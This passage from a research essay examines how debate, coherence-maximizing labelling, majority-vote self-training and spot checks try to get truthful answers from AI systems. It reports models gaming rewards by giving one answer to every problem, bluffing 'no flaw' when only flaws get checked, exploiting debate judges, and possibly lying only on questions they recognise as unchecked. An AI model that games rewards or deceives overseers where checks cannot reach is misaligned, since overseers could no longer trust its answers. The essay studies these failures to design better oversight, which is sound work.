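Before some of the debates, the researchers described to the models a judge who would disagree with them, then let them choose which side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, as the zero-sum analysis predicts for debaters who expect a biased judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge strongly favoured whoever spoke second. By Kovařík and Carey's test, this preference is a sign that the debates weren't tracking the truth, although these questions may not have had true answers.

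Like most other researchers, Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that little work has used debate as a training reward, and uses a substitute that takes less compute. It has a model write several versions of each speech and keeps the best one, which imitates some of the pressure that training would create.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used prover-estimator debate to train small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger models, including GPT-5 mini, judged the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of debates to make its probabilities match those judgements, and trained the prover on its rewards after every fifth round.

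Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

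Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into degenerate or uninformative strategies and attribute it to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But their measurements show that the prover hardly changed from the model they started with, so it may never have played well enough to exploit the game. They say the results don't refute prover-estimator debate, and they list small models and short debates among the limitations. The study does show that a proof about a game's equilibrium is little help if training never gets near that equilibrium.

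Competition between debaters may also create problems that a simple two-player analysis misses. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026) finds that "debate hacking" affects both competitive and consensus-seeking debates. Competing models have an incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses, while those seeking consensus have an incentive to give whatever answer the others will accept. The outcome of a consensus-seeking debate therefore again depends on whether that answer is the truth or a familiar mistake.

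## How much do methods that reward consistency depend on it?

In debate, a judge can favour the truth even if the debaters don't expect each other to tell it. Some other methods have neither a judge nor a set of correct answers. They favour whatever fits the model's other answers, so they can find the truth only through consistency.

Methods that reward consistency have the same problem as coordination games, even though the model usually isn't trying to guess what a partner will say. Many sets of answers fit together equally well, and the method ends up with whichever set is most natural to the model. Its designers need that set to be the true one.

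### Contrast-consistent search

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS turns a question such as "Does this program have a flaw?" into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It records the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, as the model reads each statement. A simple formula called a probe then converts these activations into a probability that each statement is true.

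Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. If it gives "yes" a probability of p⁺ and "no" a probability of p⁻, its loss on that question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average loss. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01.

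Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged because of the relabelling symmetry, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns hoped that only a few features of a model would behave like truth in this sense, so that an overseer could choose among them. These might include what the model believes and what a person would say.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the loss gives no reason to expect that only a few properties satisfy it. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the program's name starts with a vowel, by answering p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so the probe scores as well as any probe that finds the truth could.

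The proof allows the probe to be any function, but in practice CCS uses linear probes, which can find only properties that the model represents linearly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that CCS often picked out other features instead of correctness, such as whether a claim agreed with a character in the prompt or whether the text contained irrelevant extra words. Researchers now use CCS mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

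### Internal coherence maximization

The best known of these newer methods, internal coherence maximization (ICM), works with the model's answers rather than its activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The aim is to label a set of claims as true or false without human help, then train the model on those labels.

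ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and α is a weight. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. Suppose the claims are "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests". Labeling both true makes each label easy to predict from the other, because the same idea of harmlessness explains both.

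Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict. The contradiction count rules this out, using simple rules such as "two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right". Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick another claim, preferably one that is logically related to those already labelled. It can also be a claim that already has a label.
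3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search continues.

Step 5 lets the search accept some bad changes early, so it doesn't get stuck with its first guesses. Step 4 matters because the score barely penalises contradictions. The researchers start with α = 50, and their formula counts each contradictory pair twice. Raising the probability of a single label from 90% to 94% then outweighs a contradiction.

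The results were good enough that the researchers at first suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Using ICM's labels | Using other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
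| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human ratings) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) | not tested |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the last task, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using ICM's labels and the other using high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

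ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and asked which of two poems was better, counting the one that mentioned the sun as correct. The model judges poems by other standards, and making its answers more consistent would not lead it to prefer poems about the sun. They conclude that ICM can't bring out a concept unless it is already salient to the model, and salience is also what makes an option a focal point.

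The same procedure can converge on things other than truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer how people from different countries would answer survey questions. ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on one set of questions, compared with 71.2% for the real survey answers, though performance for Brazil fell. This result is useful to an overseer who wants to know what a group believes, but it also shows that a group's opinions can be as coherent to a model as the facts are, so the prompt has to specify which of them to infer.

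### How much does coherence contribute?

Some of ICM's success may have simpler causes. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods on the same tasks. On Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples, so seeing the format of the task was apparently enough. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, but correct labels helped more.

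They also removed the contradictions from the model's first guesses and trained on the result, which nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's guesses in one round as examples for the next, closed much of the remaining gap. These methods still depend on the model's existing idea of the right answer, but they show that reaching ICM's scores on these tests doesn't require an elaborate search for coherence.

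Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself, even though they used the published code and confirmed the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but an overseer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

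The TruthfulQA result needs particular care as evidence that ICM can avoid popular misconceptions, because the test's rule for contradictions drew on the answer key. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, ICM was in effect given the information that several of the suggested answers were either all true or all false. If the model could identify one of them as false, it could label the others correctly without any knowledge of them. Shrivastava and colleagues say that this leak may explain some of the performance, though they don't estimate how much.

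Wen and colleagues ran a test that does support a role for coherence. They found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. That helps with training, but it also means ICM's mistakes are likely to fit the rest of its answers, which makes the mistakes harder for an overseer to notice.

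### Coherence as regularization

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why making answers fit together could also make them more accurate. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where each P is the probability the model gives to an answer after seeing the earlier ones. With the sign reversed, χ is also roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down for someone who has the same model, since predictable answers take less space. ICM's score is slightly different, because it predicts each answer from all the others and not just from the earlier ones.

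In one example, a model is asked which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. It assigns a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both and divides the other 70% equally among four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. If the question is only about burgers, mustard is a better answer than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, because every other pair has a probability of at most 17.5%.

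If those probabilities are right, the coherent pair is the most likely to be entirely correct, but it averages only 0.6 correct answers, compared with 0.7 for mustard and ketchup. So maximising coherence can slightly lower accuracy even when the model's beliefs are reasonable.

Regularization means penalising complicated explanations so that a model doesn't mistake accidents in its data for real patterns. Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence works in this way when some correct answers are available. If an overseer knows the answers to N randomly chosen questions, then with probability 1 − δ, a set's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

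√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 known answers and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe, and 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. With no known answers, the formula gives no guarantee, however coherent the set is.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the missing support comes from the pretrained model, which has already learned from vast amounts of text. They prove that their worst-case guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They note that this result concerns a lower bound on accuracy, not typical performance, and that they haven't compared coherence directly with other kinds of regularization. They only conjecture that coherence can work without any known answers, and they give an informal argument for it.

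One objection is that conspiracy theories can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that most of them contradict what the model learned in pretraining and so have low coherence from the start. This is a reasonable answer for theories that conflict with most of what people write, but it doesn't cover an error that all the training text shares, such as the claim in 1950 textbooks that humans have 48 chromosomes. On this account, truth is focal for a language model to the extent that its training text made it so.

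Qiu and colleagues also describe debate as an exact case of coherence optimization. In the debate they analyse, two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in response to each other, with no judge and no winner. Their result therefore doesn't apply to the debate Irving and colleagues proposed.

In one of their experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 maths problems, using its answers to some as examples for the others. Accuracy rose from about 25% to 36% after 40 rounds. But each run peaked before the end, usually around round 20, and these peaks averaged 46%. As with ICM on Alpaca, continuing to optimize coherence eventually made the answers worse.

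### When something else is more salient than the truth

The standard tests are unusually favourable to these methods because they contain few salient features other than the truth. Canavan and colleagues built harder tests from pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, by adding an irrelevant feature to a solution chosen at random. When the feature was a character who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A character's opinion is probably much more salient to a language model than a verb ending, which would explain why it lowered accuracy more.

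They also tested whether the methods could separate true political statements from false ones, using statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The exceptions combined the outputs of many probes. Labeling the statements by political leaning is perfectly consistent, and nothing in the methods ruled it out.

The next test used data in which one answer was much more common than the other. Most programs that an overseer wants to check will be safe, but CCS assumes roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless sequences of computer commands, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking harmless sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored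 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. In this case, training on a few easy facts that people had checked worked better than relying on a large amount of consistency.

Some questions have no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their labels for the opinions as to those for the maths. An overseer who relied on that confidence would treat opinions as facts.

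These results don't show exactly how ICM would perform, because the researchers used bootstrapping in its place to save compute. The researchers also acknowledge that some of their tests are artificial. But the results show a practical danger for the whole approach. People want these methods for questions they can't answer, so they may not notice when a method fails.

### Rewarding the most common answer

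Majority-vote training brings the problem closer to a coordination game, because copies of one model earn a reward for matching each other. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a simple version:

1. The model answers a maths problem 32 times.
2. The training program treats the most common final answer as correct.
3. Each attempt earns 1 if it gave that answer and 0 if it didn't.
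4. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process continues with new problems.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't seen. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the sets, the method worked as well as training on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as it did with correct answers, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The reward suddenly jumped at the same point.

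He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early gains. If p is the probability of the most common answer, training fully on one vote would change it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β controls how closely the model has to stick to its previous behaviour. This multiplies the odds on the leading answer by e^(1/β) and shrinks every other answer in proportion. Suppose the odds double each time, and the model starts by giving one answer half the time and another 40% of the time.

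| Updates | Leading answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% |
| 3 | 89% | 9% |
| 4 | 94% | 5% |

If the leading answer is right, accuracy on the question rises from 50% to 94%. If the second answer is right, accuracy falls from 40% to 5%. If the leading answer is right on 60 of 100 such questions and the second answer on the other 40, average accuracy starts at 46% and approaches 60%. An overseer who looked only at the average would see steady improvement while the model was becoming almost certain of 40 wrong answers.

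He and colleagues tested whether training corrects individual answers. They trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward that favours responses the model is confident in. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

The leader at the start doesn't always win. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied questions where two answers begin almost level. Random variation in the first few votes can put the second answer ahead, and training then reinforces that lead. In the simplest case, where training adjusts each answer separately, the chance that the second answer wins is approximately

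P(Z > gap / (σ√η)).

Here Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference in log-odds, η is the training step size, and σ measures the randomness of the votes. If the second answer has a 30% chance of winning, cutting the step size to a quarter reduces this to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore favour the answer the model already preferred, whether or not it is true.

Real models use the same parameters for many answers, so lowering the probability of one answer can also lower another's. Hwang and colleagues used measurements of this effect to predict, before training, which answers would win on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer later took the lead on any of them.

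### From wrong answers to one answer for everything

This reinforcement explains how wrong answers become entrenched, but not why accuracy can fall on questions that the model used to get right. Such a drop requires the model to learn something that applies across questions. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question would earn the highest possible reward. After the collapse, their model wrote nearly random text and then almost the same final answer to every problem.

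*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example. A model trained by majority vote on science questions was asked how to prepare a sugar solution and how fast a wheel would turn. In both cases, it worked out the correct answer but then gave 0 as its final answer. Every copy answered 0, so every copy earned full reward. Although the model could still work out the truth, it had reached the same kind of equilibrium as the players in the Halloween experiment, who learned to claim M&M's whatever sweet they had received.

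Careful training settings delay the collapse but don't seem to prevent it in long runs on large sets of problems. He et al. compared five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. With the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps. Agreement can also rise without even an early gain in accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a model on problems from the 2024 AIME and found that its answers became uniform much faster when the reward was based on majority votes than when it was based on correct answers, with no matching gain in accuracy.

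Majority voting can still teach a model something useful when many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains this by considering whole batches of questions rather than single questions. According to Hwang and colleagues' summary of the explanation, mistakes on different questions push the model in inconsistent directions and so cancel out. A result from He and colleagues is consistent with this. When they trained a model separately on six problems where its reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it still learned to solve two other problems correctly.

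Mistakes cancel only if they have little in common. A habit that helps on every question, such as answering 0 or agreeing with the user, pushes the model in the same direction each time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong more often on hard questions.

One remedy Shafayat and colleagues tried was to set aside 1% of the problems, with correct answers, and use them to decide when to stop training. This preserved nearly all of the gains, but it requires some known answers. They also tried training on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse even when they judged easiness by how often the model agreed with itself.

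The remaining remedy was to collect all the votes from the original model before training began. The model then had to match a fixed list of answers, so it could no longer earn more reward by getting its copies to converge on something new. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes. In effect, the fixed list removes the coordination game, but the model is still rewarded for repeating mistakes in the original votes.

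Training on a small set of problems is also safer. With only 30 problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, so all its attempts earn the same reward and training has nothing left to reinforce. Other safeguards try to detect a wrong majority before it takes hold, for example by checking whether promising minority answers are disappearing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but that the reward still comes from the model's own answers and so cannot independently guarantee that they are right.

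### Using contradictions only to find errors

An overseer can rely much less on consistency by treating contradictions as a sign of error without rewarding their absence. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) took this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't grade, either because the system is better than any person or because nobody knows the answer yet.

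Researchers checked whether AI systems broke rules that people can understand. A chess engine should give the same evaluation to two versions of a position that differ only by a symmetry of the game, yet a very strong engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations. GPT-4's forecasts implied that a sports record would get better and then worse again, which is impossible. In another test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

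Paleka and other colleagues extended the idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone could sell it two tickets for 60p each, one on each candidate, that pay £1 if that candidate wins. The model would pay £1.20 and get back at most £1, so it would lose at least 20p whoever wins. This loss measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. It also shows that the two forecasts must be wrong by at least 20 percentage points in total, whatever the true chances are.

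The researchers found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate once the results were known, so the test is useful for comparing forecasters before the events happen. But consistency is not a substitute for accuracy, since a forecaster who gave both candidates in a two-person race a 50% chance would pass this check perfectly.

When a model's answers contradict each other, or two oracles disagree, at least one answer must be wrong, even if a popular misconception is a far more natural answer for the model than the truth. Training on consistency needs the much stronger assumption that the model will settle on the true set of answers out of all the consistent ones. If a consistency check misses a consistent lie, the overseer is no worse off than before, provided they don't take a pass as proof, but training that rewards the lie makes the model more likely to repeat it.

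Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a consistency check exposes 50 of the wrong ones. The overseer can investigate those 50 and knows that others may remain. If training then penalises contradictions until the check finds none, the model may have corrected the 50 answers, or it may have changed other answers to fit them. The check gives the same result either way, so the overseer has lost a source of information. Choosing among many models by their score on the same check causes a milder version of this problem.

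Qiu and colleagues tried a more ambitious kind of detection, which looks for answers that fit together poorly without actually contradicting each other. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related maths problems, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to be wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions. Taken one at a time, the deceptive solutions looked more plausible to it than the honest ones. The researchers then measured how much easier each group of solutions was to predict together than separately:

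log P(all the solutions together) − Σ log P(each solution alone).

The honest solutions scored higher on this measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution fits less well with solutions to related problems because it has to avoid true statements that would expose it. This is the earlier argument that a lie needs further lies, and here even a model too weak to follow the mathematics could use it.

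The result is promising, but this kind of detection works only if honest answers fit together better than dishonest ones, which logic alone doesn't guarantee. GPT-5 had been instructed to deceive and had no reason to make its false solutions match. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the measure would catch deception that arises naturally or that training has adapted to avoid detection. A system rewarded for scoring well on the measure could learn to tell lies that fit together.

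## How much checking against the facts removes dishonest equilibria?

When answers contradict each other, an overseer knows that at least one is wrong, but needs the facts to find out which. A few random checks can keep systems honest if a system faces a large penalty when a check exposes a false answer.

Suppose the overseer checks each answer with probability *c*. A checked answer earns 1 if it's true and loses *L* if it's false. An unchecked answer earns 1 if it matches the other systems' answers and 0 if it doesn't. Take the worst case for honesty, in which system A is certain that all the others will repeat the same falsehood. A's expected payoffs are:

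- from the truth: *c*
- from the falsehood: (1 − *c*) − *cL*

The truth matches nobody, so it pays only when the overseer checks. It is still the better choice when

*c* > 1/(2 + *L*).

| Penalty for a false answer, *L* | Truth is better if the overseer checks more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of answers |
| 8 | 10% |
| 98 | 1% |
| 998 | 0.1% |

Above the threshold, the dishonest equilibrium is gone. A does better by telling the truth even if it is certain that everyone else will tell the same lie, and no other expectation favours lying more, so A does better by telling the truth whatever it expects of the others. The penalty for failing a check achieves this because it falls only on false answers. A penalty for disagreement could never do so, because an honest system would incur it when the others lie.

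Fewer checks are enough if A has some confidence in the others. If A thinks another system will tell the truth with probability *t* and repeat the falsehood with probability *q*, the truth is better when

*c*/(1 − *c*) > (*q* − *t*)/(1 + *L*).

With *L* = 8, *q* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.4, the overseer has to check only about 2% of answers instead of 10%, and it doesn't have to check any if the truth is at least as likely as the lie. Checks can make up for the truth being a weaker focal point than the lie.

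A system with its own reasons to lie needs more checking. If an undetected lie is worth an extra *g* to the system, the threshold rises to (1 + *g*)/(2 + *g* + *L*). With *L* = 98 and *g* = 9, that is about 9% instead of 1%.

### What the threshold takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the overseer can check any of the answers, that the systems can't tell which ones it will check, and that the checker is right.

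Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who suggested comparing separate oracles, also proposed verifying a random selection of an oracle's answers. They warned that this fails if the oracle can recognise the test questions, because it can then answer those honestly and lie on the rest.

Language models are already fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test as more likely to be a test than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of six models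 also distinguish tests from real use. Neither result shows that models use this ability to decide when to lie.

But it could defeat the 1% threshold. Suppose a system correctly flags 80% of test questions and wrongly flags 20% of real ones, a score of 80% on the same scale. The overseer makes 2% of its questions tests and sets *L* at 98. Only about 0.5% of the unflagged questions are then tests, so the system does better by repeating a shared lie on those questions. To prevent this, the overseer would have to make about 4% of all questions tests.

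A better solution is to choose which answers to check after the systems have given them. The checked questions are then ordinary ones that the systems can't identify in advance. This still leaves the questions that nobody knows how to check, and a capable system can probably tell which those are.

The checker may also share the misconception. If it takes the falsehood for the right answer with probability *e*, the threshold becomes

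*c* > 1/(1 + (1 + *L*)(1 − 2*e*)).

With *L* = 98 and *e* = 0.4, the overseer has to check about 5% of answers instead of 1%. If *e* is one half, no amount of checking is enough, and if it is higher, each check makes honesty less attractive. For example, geneticists in 1950 believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, so a geneticist marking answers then would have penalised any system that gave the correct number, 46.

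Using very large penalties in place of checks also punishes honest mistakes. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model earned 1 for a correct answer to a school maths problem, earned 0 for "I don't know", and was penalised for a wrong answer. The model was right 70% of the time before training, so answering was worthwhile on average only if the penalty was below about 2.3. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3, probably because it improved during training. When the penalty was about 9, it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything. An overseer who wants to use *L* = 98 should therefore expect systems to avoid hard questions if they can.

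### Does rewarding agreement reduce the need for checks?

An overseer who checks a few answers still has to decide how to reward the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that rewarding agreement, although it uses more information, often increases the amount of checking needed to get honest answers.

The motivating example is students who mark each other's essays, with teaching assistants available to mark a few. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and grammar, which takes almost none. Length and grammar are weak evidence of quality, but every student who glances sees the same thing. As with the "security tested" comment, a peer prediction rule can't distinguish between the two kinds of evidence.

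The proof starts with two kinds of evidence that students could report honestly in equilibrium, where the first pays at least as well as the second under the rule. In a class where the first kind is the irrelevant one, honest marking pays no more than glancing, and strictly less if reading takes effort. This argument applies to any rule that compares only the students' reports and doesn't rely on knowing in advance how their evidence is distributed.

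Gao and colleagues then compared two schemes that pay a student for agreeing with a teaching assistant whenever one has marked the same essay. For the other essays, one scheme uses peer prediction and the other pays everyone the same amount. They proved that the flat payment needs no more checks than peer prediction and usually gives a stronger guarantee. The flat payment makes honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do, while peer prediction with the same number of checks may not even make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The result covers every peer prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the evidence, though for some of these it holds only with a symmetric scoring rule.

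The earlier example of two systems inspecting programs shows how large the difference can be. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest systems earned 0.30 each on average, and systems that both followed an irrelevant comment earned 0.45. Suppose an honest inspection takes effort worth 0.03. When the overseer checks an answer, it applies the same rule with an expert in place of the other system, so an honest system earns 0.30 and one that follows the comment earns nothing.

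| Reward for unchecked answers | What the checks achieve | Share of answers to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | Honesty is better whatever the other system does | More than 10% |
| Peer prediction | Honesty pays more than following the comment together | More than 40% |
| Peer prediction | Following the comment together stops being an equilibrium | More than 64% |

With a flat payment, a check only has to make up for the effort of inspecting the program. With peer prediction, it also has to outweigh what a system would lose by not following the comment when the others do.

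The threshold of 1/(2 + *L*) also exists only because the overseer rewards agreement on unchecked answers. With a flat payment, telling the truth earns *c* more than the flat amount and lying earns *cL* less, so any amount of checking is enough when honesty takes no effort. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) makes a similar point about effort. It also notes that the 2016 comparison covers only scores that add up across tasks, so other payment rules might do better.

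Peer prediction still has an advantage for an overseer who accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several, since it needs no checks to achieve that. But that overseer has to rely on truth being focal. Flat payments are also a practical problem in training, because a system learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it answers. If the overseer checks 1% of answers, the other 99% provide no guidance. This may explain why developers are tempted to reward agreement anyway.

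Gao and colleagues cite work in which two of them used checks with flat payments in a large class for three years and reported that the scheme worked well. The drawback is that the number of students to check grows in proportion to the size of the class, as *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proves for its own scheme. Arranging the students in layers can avoid this. Teaching assistants check the top layer, which gives those students a reason to be honest. Peer prediction then rewards each lower layer, and the honesty of one layer gives the next a reason to be honest too. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) also removes the unwanted equilibria without needing more checks for each new worker. The growth in checks matters less for AI systems, because an overseer who trains one model and runs many copies has only one set of habits to correct.

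### When the overseer can check only one of the answers

If a system reports a flaw in a program, the overseer can ask for an input that triggers it and run the program on that input. A report of no flaws is much harder to confirm, because tests can miss one. So a system that avoids looking for flaws, or hides one, can safely report that there are none.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied what training does in this situation. They asked models whether short Python functions were correct. The answer "correct" always earned *b*, even for a buggy function. "Buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. A model that finds such an input with probability *p* expects *pr* from trying, so trying is worth more than bluffing when

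*pr* > *b*.

One of their models found a valid input 73.5% of the time, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. They tested the rule on two code models, a school maths task and several versions of a logic puzzle. Most training runs well below the threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, and no run above it did. A few runs slightly below the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding proof before it stopped looking for it.

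This is good evidence that a simple calculation of payoffs can predict what training will do, at least for models with up to about 4 billion parameters. It also shows that a system can learn to bluff without a partner to coordinate with. Before training began, the researchers trained a probe to read the right answer to the logic puzzle from the model's activations. The same probe could still separate the two kinds of puzzle after the model had learned to bluff, so the activations still contained the difference even though the model had stopped reporting it.

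If the answer that the overseer can check earns a larger reward, models may give it even when it is false. When *pr* was three times *b*, both code models started calling about half of the correct functions buggy. Before training, they had called 80% and 74% of them correct.

An overseer can respond by having its expert check the answers that a dishonest AI could otherwise give without being caught. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) analyses rules under which the chance of a check depends on what someone reports. For programs, the overseer would test every claimed flaw automatically and have the expert check only a random sample of the "no flaw" answers.

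### Where checking has become cheap

Dishonest equilibria disappear if a system can prove whichever answer is correct. In the logic puzzle, the model could write out a proof for "yes" or for "no", and a simple program could check either one. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only valid proofs, the model stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout training.

AI systems can now prove that the answer is "no flaw" for some questions about real software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, and it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In mathematics, people needed months to verify the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from 1995. According to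 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check, which has 13 million lines of code.

The overseer doesn't have to trust the system that wrote a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof. The overseer can therefore check every proof rather than a sample, and what other systems say no longer matters.

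However, a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the software proofs show that programs won't crash or misuse memory when started from 239 test entry points, with inputs under 64 MB, on a modelled computer. A program that never crashes can still send a customer's password to the wrong person. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. A misconception that the overseer shares with the AI systems can affect those judgements without making the proof invalid.

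Many other questions have no proof to check. An overseer can score a forecast only after the event, and may never find out whether a research plan was the best one available or whether a novel was ready for publishers.

### Does honesty carry over to questions nobody can check?

The overseer has to hope that what a system learns from checked answers will carry over to questions whose answers aren't checked. Evidence is mixed on whether skills carry over from easy questions to hard ones.

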